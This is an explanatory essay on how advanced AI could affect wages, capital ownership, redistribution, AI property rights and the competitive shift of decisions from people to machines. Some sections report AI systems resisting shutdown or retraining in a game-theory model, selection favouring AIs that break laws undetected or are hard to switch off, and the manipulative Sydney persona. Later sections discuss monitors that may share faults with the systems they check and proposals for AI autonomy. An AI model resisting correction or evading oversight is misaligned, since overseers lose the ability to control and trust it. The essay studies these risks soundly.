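People may want some services only from other people, however good the machines become. Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind can have a large effect, using the following measure of a consumer's satisfaction:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the consumer's quantity of machine-made goods, and L is her quantity of human services, such as live concerts. Machine goods can give her up to 10 points of satisfaction, and human services only up to 1. But machines can keep making more goods, while the number of people stays the same. If L stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of her spending that goes to human services rises from 9% to 52% to 99%. The share rises because once she has nearly everything machines can offer, she values another concert more than even a large quantity of extra goods.

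Trammell nevertheless doubts that labour's share will stay high. Natural beaches and historical artefacts will be scarce in a rich economy too, not just human service. Armies, lawyers and advertisers compete with their rivals, so they can absorb ever more machine output without having enough. Some people also have desires that are very hard to satisfy, such as living longer or, for some philanthropists, creating huge numbers of happy digital minds. Time is also limited, so a person who watches a mediocre human show gives up an evening of something better. Many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and Trammell thinks rich passengers wouldn't switch back even if the human driver were free.

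Workers could still earn good wages from a small share of a large economy. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 1% while output per person rose 215-fold, the average worker would earn more than three times as much as before. Higher land prices could cancel some of that gain, and most of the pay might go to a few stars. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of US output, so these jobs would have to expand greatly to support most of the population. They would also depend on customers who had money to spend and were human or shared human tastes.

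There is little direct evidence on how strong the preference is. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) treats Starbucks as an early test, because machines that could replace much of its staff have existed for years and the company has increasingly automated its coffee-making. People still serve the coffee, which may be because customers like the contact or because the machines aren't yet good at the rest of the job.

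Governments could create similar demand by law. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people even though machines could do it, such as that of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing even when full automation was technically possible, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

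### Wages on the way to full automation

Wages could fall below their present level even without a shortage of land. Restrepo's proof compares a world with AGI to one with no compute at all, whereas today's workers already earn more because they have computers and other machines. In *Discussion*, their published response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

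Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines can do the simpler ones, up to a limit that rises over time. While some tasks still need people, automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from workers. Investment in more machines raises wages, because when the automated tasks have plenty of capital, the human ones become the bottleneck. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, wages can collapse even before every task is automated.

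When machines can do every task, an extra person adds no more than she would have added in an economy with no capital. Her wage then equals the minimum that Restrepo proved, which can be far below what she earned when her work was the bottleneck. The size of the drop depends on how easily capital can replace labour close to full automation. This can't be estimated from past data, so the prediction that her wage falls is more reliable than any estimate of how far.

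*Wages under superintelligence* describes a similar outcome, in which AI owners outbid people for equipment. If a person with a tractor harvests 100 sacks of potatoes and an AI system with the same tractor harvests 1,000, the AI's owner can pay far more to rent it, and the person has to dig by hand. Building more tractors doesn't help if each one earns more with AI, so her wage can fall to what she can produce without equipment. It would fall further if she lost the potato field too.

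In simulations by Korinek and Suh, output and wages could follow very different paths depending on which tasks remain for humans. If machines automate a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, both keep rising much as they did over the past century. In two faster scenarios, full automation arrives within 20 years or within five. Output grows up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In a fourth scenario, AI automates many jobs quickly but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages fall sharply, then recover once investment has caught up. Adding a factor of production in fixed supply worsens the outlook for wages, while automating research improves it.

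In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that wages also depend on how firms organise themselves. They distinguish skill at tasks from coordination, the ability to work well in large groups. Their main example has 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A copy of an AI agent costs 1 unit to run. Without AI, the coders and writers earn about 4.15 units each and the coordinators 2.41.

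AI that matches the average person lowers these wages to 2.90 and 1.30, but everyone keeps a job. Teams of people can still beat more capable machines because the team members' skills complement one another. A coder who can't write and a writer who can't code are nearly three times as productive per person when they work together. When AI becomes better than every human at both tasks but not at coordination, the coders and writers earn 0.39 and the coordinators 0.48. If AI also coordinates so well that larger firms are always more productive, one AI firm takes over the main market. The coders and writers find work in a smaller market, and the coordinators lose their jobs.

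The coders and writers keep their jobs in this example partly because they are willing to work for very little. Imas and colleagues assume that a person can get 0.25 units without working and will accept any job that pays more. A wage of 0.39 is less than a tenth of what a coder earned before AI, and the model doesn't include the cost of living. When Imas and colleagues raised the income available outside work to 1 unit, people became much easier to displace. In one case, mixed firms gradually let go of their human specialists as AI improved at its tasks. In another, AI improved at coordination until firms without people became cheaper than firms without AI, and all 12 specialists lost their jobs at once.

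Sudden job losses of this kind could follow a long period in which AI had little visible effect on employment. Imas and colleagues present their results as possible scenarios, not forecasts, and they assume the cost of running an AI agent stays fixed. Competition for energy would raise that cost, which would help people keep their jobs, but would also make food more expensive.

Many people would probably be out of work before wages fell below subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz note that an employer can't get useful work from someone who earns too little to eat properly. If the market wage fell that low, firms would therefore stop hiring at it, and the main effect would be unemployment. Only people with another source of income could afford to take the remaining jobs.

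## Whether owning capital and land would keep humans in control

Efficient machines add to the power of whoever directs them. If people own the machines and the land, competition from the machines lowers their wages but still makes them richer, because rents rise by far more than wages fall. This is the strongest reply to the efficiency argument, because its proponents accept that AI will outcompete human workers and deny only that people will lose control as a result.

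The reply works only if AI systems do what their owners intend, since a machine with aims of its own doesn't add to its owner's power. Courts and police also have to keep enforcing human property rights, even against rivals who could put the property to better use. Ownership has to be broad too, because if a few thousand families owned every machine, humans would still be in control, but most people would have no more say over the future than if AI systems had taken over.

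### Redistribution from a much larger economy

Shulman thinks people could live very well even if they owned nothing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that governments already redistribute a large share of output, with government spending at about half of GDP in some countries. If output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and states kept redistributing at present rates, people could be hundreds of times richer than today. A far smaller share would be enough to end poverty. If output per person rose a thousandfold, sharing 1% of it equally would give everyone ten times today's output per person.

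High taxes now discourage work and investment. Shulman expects that effect to become very small once natural resources limit the economy, because a state can auction the use of land or sunlight without reducing the supply. In his example, a typical worker could earn $500,000 a year in wages or receive $100 million a year from resource revenue. He thinks voters in a democracy would readily choose the resource revenue.

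Some countries have far more land per person than others. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Canada and Australia have only a few. Shulman replies that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, and that if waste heat limits growth, governments could share out heat quotas by population. Sharing either the resources or the quotas would require agreements that states have not yet made.

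The early years would be harder. Suppose workers receive 60% of output before automation, and their wages disappear when output has only doubled. Replacing their income would take 30% of the new total, on top of what governments already spend. If a state waited for output to grow a thousandfold before replacing those wages, people would be without an income for about ten doublings.

Shulman's case depends on citizens keeping some political influence, or on rulers choosing to share. Norway and Alaska spread their oil revenue widely, but in some other oil-producing countries a small elite takes most of it. Dictators now need people to staff their armies and pay taxes, which limits how badly they can treat the population, but robots would remove that limit. Shulman adds that automated police could obey a president alone or a parliament as well, and that the arrangement could be very hard to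 change later. Emigration would offer some protection if other states admitted people and the dictator let them leave.

Trammell has suggested a way to tell when rulers could do without workers. In an interview with Epoch AI, he describes tracing each dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers to see how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If the whole dollar goes to capital, the supply chain needs no human labour, and a ruler could keep buying robot police from it without the population's support. Trammell found that these shares had barely changed for US industries, and that the split for semiconductors was about even. The detailed figures for semiconductors come out only every five years, so they could miss a rapid change.

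### How quickly the human share could shrink

If all owners earned the same return and saved the same fraction of it, each would keep the same share of the world's wealth forever. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that AI would freeze inequality in this way, because everyone would have about equally good investment advice. But people have to spend some of their wealth to live, and other owners might not. The difference in spending determines how fast the human share falls:

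years for the ratio of human to other wealth to halve = 0.69 ÷ extra fraction of wealth that humans spend each year

If humans spend 2 percentage points more of their wealth each year than other owners do, the ratio of human wealth to other owners' wealth halves every 35 years. Humans who started with 99% of all wealth would own half of it after about 230 years.

Fast growth can greatly shorten the time it takes for humans' share of wealth to shrink. Suppose the economy doubles every year, other owners reinvest their whole return, and humans spend a fifth of theirs. Human wealth then doubles every 15 months instead of every 12. In five years, the other owners double their wealth five times and humans double theirs four times, so the ratio of human wealth to the other owners' wealth halves. Humans who started with 99% would own half after 33 years, though they would also be tens of millions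 of times richer.

Growth on that scale couldn't happen on Earth, where energy use can double only about nine times. If wealth grew in step with energy, humans would still hold about 97% of all wealth after nine doublings. If machine industry then spread through the solar system and grew by another factor of two billion, the human share would fall to about 28%.

People could also slow the loss by spending a fixed sum each year instead of a fixed fraction. If the economy doubles every year, someone who starts with $1 million and spends $50,000 a year ends up about 7% behind an owner who spends nothing, however long the growth lasts. Someone who starts with $50,000 and spends the same amount runs out of money within two years.

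Landowners can spend all their rent and still keep their share of the land, because its supply is fixed, unlike factory owners, who fall behind rivals who build more factories if they spend all their profit. If fixed resources eventually earn most of the world's income, as in Korinek's model, people who never sold their land could keep their share indefinitely. But they would have to turn down enormous offers, and their land would not give them a share of the sunlight in space, which nobody owns yet.

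The other owners could be AI systems, if the law allowed them to hold property or failed to stop them, or foundations that save nearly everything. US foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this rule would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. A firm that pays nothing out still belongs to its shareholders, but they can spend its wealth only by selling their shares, and the buyers will tend to be owners who save more. States could also reinvest faster than households, which would weaken human control only where citizens had no influence over the state.

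### The precedent of the landed aristocracy

In the 2024 essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave further reasons to doubt that ownership would last. Industry needed huge investments, and Europe's landowners had most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best, and in many countries this happened without violence.

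Millidge attributes this partly to a change in what counted as capital. Factories and railways grew much faster than farms, and most of the growth went to new firms in which the old owners had no stake. They might have tried to buy a little of everything, but that is difficult even now, because index funds mostly track large public companies and no fund can buy into every start-up.

Owners also lose out when they know less than the people they deal with. Suppose a plot of land brings in 100 a year as a farm but would bring in 1,000 as a factory site. A landlord who understands farming but not industry might ask for 200, leaving the factory owner 800 to invest. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital in the same way when they deal with human owners.

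Small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they hold half of all wealth after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that incumbents in today's economy probably capture less than half of the value. If the original owners lost 50% of their share each round, they would have less than 1% of all wealth after seven rounds.

These figures assume that wealth flows only from the original owners to the newcomers. If a state taxed the newcomers' wealth at 1% a round and gave the money to the original owners, a 1% leak would never take the original owners' share below half. The Industrial Revolution shows how a class can lose its position, but not how likely people are to lose wealth to machines, because its newcomers were also human.

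Commenters on the essay disagreed about how badly the aristocrats did. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the survivors, since landowning nobles made up perhaps 1% of Europe's population in the 18th century and very few of their descendants live on rents today. But even if all the heirs were rich, they no longer govern, so the example still supports Millidge's point about control.

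A more persuasive reply is that if developers could align AI systems without making them less competitive, people would have AI managers and investors as capable as anyone else's and wholly devoted to their interests. The commenter who proposed this compared it to an industrial revolution in which the share of industrialists working to enrich the aristocrats matched the aristocrats' share of the capital. Such AI managers and investors would remove most of people's disadvantage in knowledge, but people would still spend more than owners who need nothing to live on.

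Millidge accepts that companies have little direct incentive to build agents that serve no human, but he expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or gradually increasing autonomy. He would prevent AI populations from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently. He expects the human share to shrink over decades or centuries, during which people would probably live much better than they do now.

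### Which humans would own the machines

Trammell and Patel assume that humans will remain the owners and ask which humans those will be. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as capital accumulated, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, so nothing would counteract the concentration of wealth.

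Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1%. Poorer households hold about half their wealth in their homes, which don't help produce chips or robots. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The US Gini coefficient, which is 0 when incomes are equal and 1 when one person receives everything, is 0.42 before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise it to about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

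Some people would save more than others, and the gap in wealth would keep growing. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, spent least and took close to the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing machines that make their workers more productive.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income could rise to 60 or 70% and then stop. It would reach 100% only if machines could perfectly replace people in everything, or if new machines remained worth building however many there were. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because old machines become obsolete sooner. If savers want a return of 5% a year and a chip loses 30% of its value each year, the chip has to earn 35% a year to be worth buying. This is a good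 objection to forecasts about the transition, but it is weaker for an economy with AGI, which by definition could replace people in every job. And if capital earned 70% of all income, a household with no shares would still miss out on most of what the economy produced.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, progressive tax on capital, applied nearly everywhere, could keep wealth from concentrating without limit. An investor can escape a national tax by putting all new investment abroad. If she starts with equal amounts in two countries, it takes her about a decade at a 5% annual return to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other, and less than a year at 100%. Robot factories could also move to the open sea or into space. Albrecht adds that as long as the economy still needs workers, taxing capital would hurt them, because fewer machines would mean lower wages.

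Landlords can't avoid a tax by moving their land abroad, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them can't raise more than that until they become scarcer. In an economy a thousand times larger, 5% would still be 50 times today's output per person. A resource tax could therefore make everyone comfortable while very few owners kept most of the wealth and the influence that comes with it.

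### Whether AI systems should own property

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel never defend their assumption that humans will remain the owners. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, even if everyone respects human property. A tax on consumption, which some economists prefer to a tax on wealth, would speed this up because AI systems would consume little and so pay little tax. By the arithmetic above, AI systems would eventually overtake humans, though this could take anywhere from a few decades to several centuries.

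Some researchers nevertheless want AI systems to own property because they think it would make people safer. The law professor Peter Salib argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), that treating AI systems as their makers' property probably raises the risk of catastrophe. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) presents the reasoning as a game. A company that owns a partly misaligned AGI has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AGI has good reason to resist, so each side does best by disabling the other first.

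Some invented payoffs show how trade could change this. If both sides hold back, each gets 10. If both attack, each gets 2. If only one attacks, it gets 12 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 2 instead of 10. Suppose that AI systems can make enforceable contracts, and that trade adds 5 to each side's payoff when both hold back. Each side then gets 15 from peace, more than the 12 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner. War is still possible, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too.

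Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would have the same effect, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it and it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. Contracts create new value for both sides. People might, for example, provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. But this requires people to have something worth buying, and Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage to argue that they will for a long time. In the wage models, a comparative advantage can be worth very little when machines compete for the same resources, so a peace based on trade would be weakest when AI was most efficient.

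Guive Assadi defends a version of this argument that doesn't require AI to want human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the automation company that Barnett also writes for. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he compares people living off their investments to the residents of Alaska, who own about a trillion dollars of property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, but then every other owner would fear being next, and people would have less reason to work and invest. In Russia, after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories, industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

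The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, replied that AI systems could take property from owners who produce nothing without threatening anyone who still does useful work. Assadi answered that every AI system can expect to become obsolete one day and will want its savings to be safe then. This argument is persuasive if many separate AI systems save up and then retire, but it fails if developers can keep upgrading the same systems, which Filan thinks may be much easier than upgrading people. Mowshowitz also notes that powerful groups have often taken a weaker group's property while continuing to respect property rights among themselves.

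In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett proposes that sufficiently capable AI agents own themselves and be free to make contracts. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes the hoped-for result as a world where humans share power with AI systems and no longer monopolise control. So even if property rights prevented a war, some of their supporters expect and accept a loss of human control.

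A more recent proposal would give AI systems many of the powers of owners without making them owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an "algorithmic corporation" that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The human owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. The law would recognise only actions that carried the certificate. The main purpose is to make clear who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm.

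Because people would own these corporations, AI systems couldn't, in theory, gradually acquire the world's wealth through them. But Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to guard their corporation's money and computing power, which they need to pursue their goals, and expect wasteful corporations to die out. A corporation can't spend the money it pays to owners on computing power, so unless owners insisted on dividends, competition might favour the corporations that paid them least.

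### Receiving income and directing its use

Proposals for sharing AI's gains differ in how much control they give people over the capital itself. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank several of them, from less control to more:

- A universal basic income gives people cash, and they can influence firms only by voting for governments that regulate them.
- A sovereign wealth fund lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even from firms that have moved abroad.
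- Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares, with dividends and possibly votes that don't pass through the state.
- Adding a "kill switch" would let the owner of a machine quickly redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value highly, so people can keep receiving payments without having economic bargaining power. This is fair evidence about income but weaker evidence about control, because pensioners can vote and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old too.

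Voting shares would give people more formal power, but maybe not much influence. Millidge points out that managers know far more about a firm than its shareholders do, and that someone with a small stake in thousands of firms has little reason to study any of them. The problem would be much worse if the managers were AI systems that thought faster than the owners and dealt mainly with one another. Owners who overruled these systems might also lose out to competitors.

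Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power without being useful, because the ability to destroy things can also force others to listen. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. Jan Kulveit, whose reply Mowshowitz endorses, expects such threats to stop working as humans lose their share of the capacity for violence. A commenter on the essay adds that engineered diseases endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have reason to keep its human population small.

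Kill switches are a less dangerous version of the same idea, since they let people withdraw their machines from the economy much as strikers withdraw their labour. The threat would work only if many owners acted together and the rest of the economy couldn't easily replace the machines they switched off. An owner needs no expertise to shut a machine down, but loses the income from it. Redirecting the machine sacrifices less income, but the owner has to understand what it is doing and what it should do instead.

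## Why competition pushes decisions from people to machines

People need time to decide how to redirect a machine, and a competitor who lets the machine decide saves that time. If the time saved is large enough, people who insist on deciding for themselves will lose customers, contracts or wars to people who don't. This could happen even if AI used more energy than people do.

### How delegation spreads

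*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed human instructions. At first, staff check everything it produces. After they find nothing to correct for a long time, the checks look like a waste of money and the company drops them. The company then finds that it can just ask for a new campaign based on past successes. To carry out such open-ended orders, the AI needs access to a bank account, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire people.

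Each step toward handing decisions to machines makes sense for the company that takes it, and its rivals must either do the same or accept higher costs. If every company kept people in charge, none would be at a disadvantage. But each gains by delegating while the others hold back, and once they have all delegated, a company that goes back to human decisions loses out. The industry can therefore end up managed by machines even though no one wanted that.

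In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that management will be one of the most attractive jobs to automate once AI can do it, because managers earn a lot and their decisions greatly affect profits. Wiblin adds that cautious companies might hold out for a while, but that keeping a human chief executive would start to look irresponsible once bolder rivals had shown that AI managers made more money.

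People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots. Early on, competition therefore pushes people to use AI, and those who do can keep their authority. The pressure to remove them begins when the delays they cause outweigh the improvements they make to their team's decisions.

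Delegation can also become hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, which leaves fewer people able to do the work later. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments face a similar problem, where each decision made without people leaves the institution less able to judge the next one, until people still vote and hold office but can no longer challenge the machines' decisions.

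### What human decisions cost

Suppose people do a fraction f of the steps in a process, and machines do the rest k times as fast as people would. Compared with people doing everything, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

speed = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ k)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can be done. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and they keep 2% of the work for themselves as reviewers. Their part still takes two days, and machines that are 100 times as fast then need just under one day for the rest. The project takes 2.98 days, so the organisation runs about 34 times as fast as one made up only of people. A rival with no human review finishes in one day, which is 100 times as fast as the all-human organisation.

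| Speed of machines relative to people | No human review | People do 0.1% | People do 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| 100 times | 100 | 91 | 34 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 500 | 48 |

Human review slows an organisation only slightly when its machines are ten times as fast as people. As the machines get faster, nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for reviewers, and an organisation where people do 2% of the work can never run more than 50 times as fast as people. Hendrycks suggests that AI could think a million times as fast as a human, since processors operate at least a million times as fast as neurons. Processor speed is a poor guide to how fast AI can work, because a model needs a huge number of operations to produce one word. But machines 100 times as fast as people are enough to give a large lead to a rival that does without human review.

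People could try to keep up by deciding faster, but their decisions would probably be worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose a response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

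Human decisions also cost money. A job that takes an expert 100 hours at $50 an hour costs $5,000. In *Joules-to-GDP*, GLM 5.2 cost $1.17 to run for each hour of expert time it saved. At that price, a company that used AI for 98 of the hours and kept two hours of human review would pay $115 for the AI and $100 for the review, or $215 in total. A rival that skipped review would pay $117 for the whole job. Review would nearly double the cost, although both companies would pay less than a twentieth of the original $5,000.

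These differences shrink when a business depends on things that AI can't make faster or cheaper. If 20 of the project's 100 days are construction work that nobody can speed up, the company with human review finishes in 22.8 days and its rival in 20.8, which is less than 10% sooner. If the $5,000 job also needs $1,000 of materials, human review adds only about 9% to the total cost. The formula also assumes that machines stop and wait for the reviewers. If they can work on other projects instead, the company's customers wait longer but its output doesn't have to fall. Speed therefore matters most in activities such as financial trading, cyberattacks and air combat, where acting second can mean losing.

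Review can also pay for itself. If an undetected mistake costs $10,000, spending $100 to review each job is worthwhile if it catches at least one such mistake per 100 jobs. Competition would then favour companies that keep their reviewers. This advantage shrinks as AI makes fewer mistakes that people can catch. It also depends on the company paying for the mistakes, and no company counts the harm to humanity from losing control among its expenses.

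### Selection among organisations and AI systems

Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI as well as to living things. Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful. Companies meet them too, because they differ in how much they delegate to machines, tend to keep their practices, and grow at different rates.

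Hendrycks draws from this the more worrying conclusion that competition will favour AI systems with fewer scruples. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes earn more. An AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Neither advantage requires the AI to want to survive or spread.

But the people who buy AI systems also help determine which ones get used, and they may not want ruthless ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI that breaks the law for its owner might also cheat its owner, so companies have good reason to avoid systems they can't trust, if they can tell which ones those are.

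*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest. When buyers can't perfectly distinguish mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants take over. In every stable outcome, the economy ends up making only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

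Companies that drop human review can be slow to displace those that keep it if their advantage is small. Suppose they start with a tenth of the market and grow 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest. They would need about 73 years to reach half the market, or about seven if they grew 30 points faster. Managers can copy a successful rival long before it drives them out of business, so delegation could spread faster than these figures suggest. Even so, a cost difference of a few per cent gives people decades to notice the shift and change the rules, while a threefold difference in speed may not.

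### Markets, states and culture without human participation

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single organisations to whole societies. They give two reasons why markets, states and culture have served people fairly well: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and none of them could function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society that could function without people.

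In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work instead, companies have less reason to produce what people want unless people get money in some other way.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. An AI-run economy could put every government in that position, and robots could replace the police and soldiers whom even dictators now need.

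Competition between states adds to the pressure to hand decisions to machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that an arms race rewards speed and lethality until meaningful human oversight becomes impractical. A government that declined to adopt a superior system could look irresponsible to its citizens.

Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves would weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered later training data, and unrelated models could then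 take on the persona after a few lines of prompting. This example is mild because people did most of the spreading and AI companies now usually train their models not to behave this way.

The three systems can weaken one another. A company that profits from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier, which brings in more profit. Attempts to fix one system can also strain another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. If the state also regulates AI-made media to protect culture, it gains more control over what its citizens believe.

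Kulveit and colleagues are more persuasive about the loss of this safeguard than about what would follow. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so political institutions can survive for decades when a state relies less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs people to run its offices and police its streets, so its example only partly tests what would happen if machines did that work too. Kulveit and colleagues also say that the links between markets, states and culture can protect people as well as harm them. Voters who still control their government could use it to restrain companies before the companies grew too powerful.

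The forecast also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If accidents or public anger stopped development halfway, companies and states would still need people, and people would keep the influence that comes from being needed.

### Whether human control has to be expensive

People already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it doesn't generally take away their power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists this as the main counterargument to the idea that humans will lose control by being worse at making decisions. A navigation app makes thousands of choices on each trip, but the driver chooses the destination and can ignore the app. So having worse judgement than software doesn't by itself take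 control away from people. The example is less reassuring about AI that also chooses the goals, as a system that manages a company would.

The number of decisions machines make is a poor measure of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

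People might be able to keep that kind of authority while hardly slowing a company down. Its directors could meet four times a year to set its goals while the machines kept working. But the directors would also have to understand what the company is doing. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Ajeya Cotra compares people in this position to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run it, but he can't tell from interviews or references which candidates would look after his interests, so he could have little control even though he can hire and fire whomever he likes.

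AI could do much of the checking. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian news report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026), OpenAI says monitoring can take about 20% of the computing power used by the work it checks. On the $117 job, that would add about $23. If a person then spent six minutes on whatever the monitor had flagged, review would cost $28, compared with $100 for two hours of human attention. But people would see only what the monitor flagged. If it shared a fault with the system it was checking, they might never learn of the problem, so cheap review depends heavily on people having at least one AI system they can reasonably trust.

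Buyers could insist on human decisions, as some now insist on organic food. Shulman doubts that many would pay for human service once they saw the alternative. A robot nanny could be available day and night, know the child well, draw on experience with millions of other children, and cost almost nothing. To pay a human nanny, you would have to work about as many hours as the nanny did. This argument is strong for services, where the buyer pays for all the time a human works, but weaker for running a company, because a few human directors add very little to the price of each product.

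People may also let AI do their buying. Hadfield and Koh explain that when AI agents shop for people, small, unrelated mistakes about what their owners want largely cancel out. But if the agents share a bias, or someone manipulates them, prices stop reflecting what people want. Companies would then respond to the agents' choices, and if people preferred human-run companies, the companies might never find out.

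Voters have a stronger tool. A law requiring human decisions applies to every company in the country, so no domestic rival can gain by dropping review. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan urges AI researchers to set clear boundaries around their own work and warns of a stronger political backlash if they simply let AI take it over. That backlash could produce such laws.

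Shulman expects companies to obey laws requiring human oversight in form only. A human would approve whatever the AI adviser recommended, much as chief executives and politicians already sign documents that their subordinates wrote, and companies would press for the law's repeal. Kulveit and colleagues also regard oversight rules as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Countries with strict rules could also fall behind countries without them, unless governments agreed to limit the competition. The rules are still of some use, because requiring a person's signature gives that person the legal power to refuse. But refusing is realistic only if the person has enough time and information to judge the decision.

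### Who decides at OpenAI

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own systems, so they offer some of the best evidence of how much work people have delegated to machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

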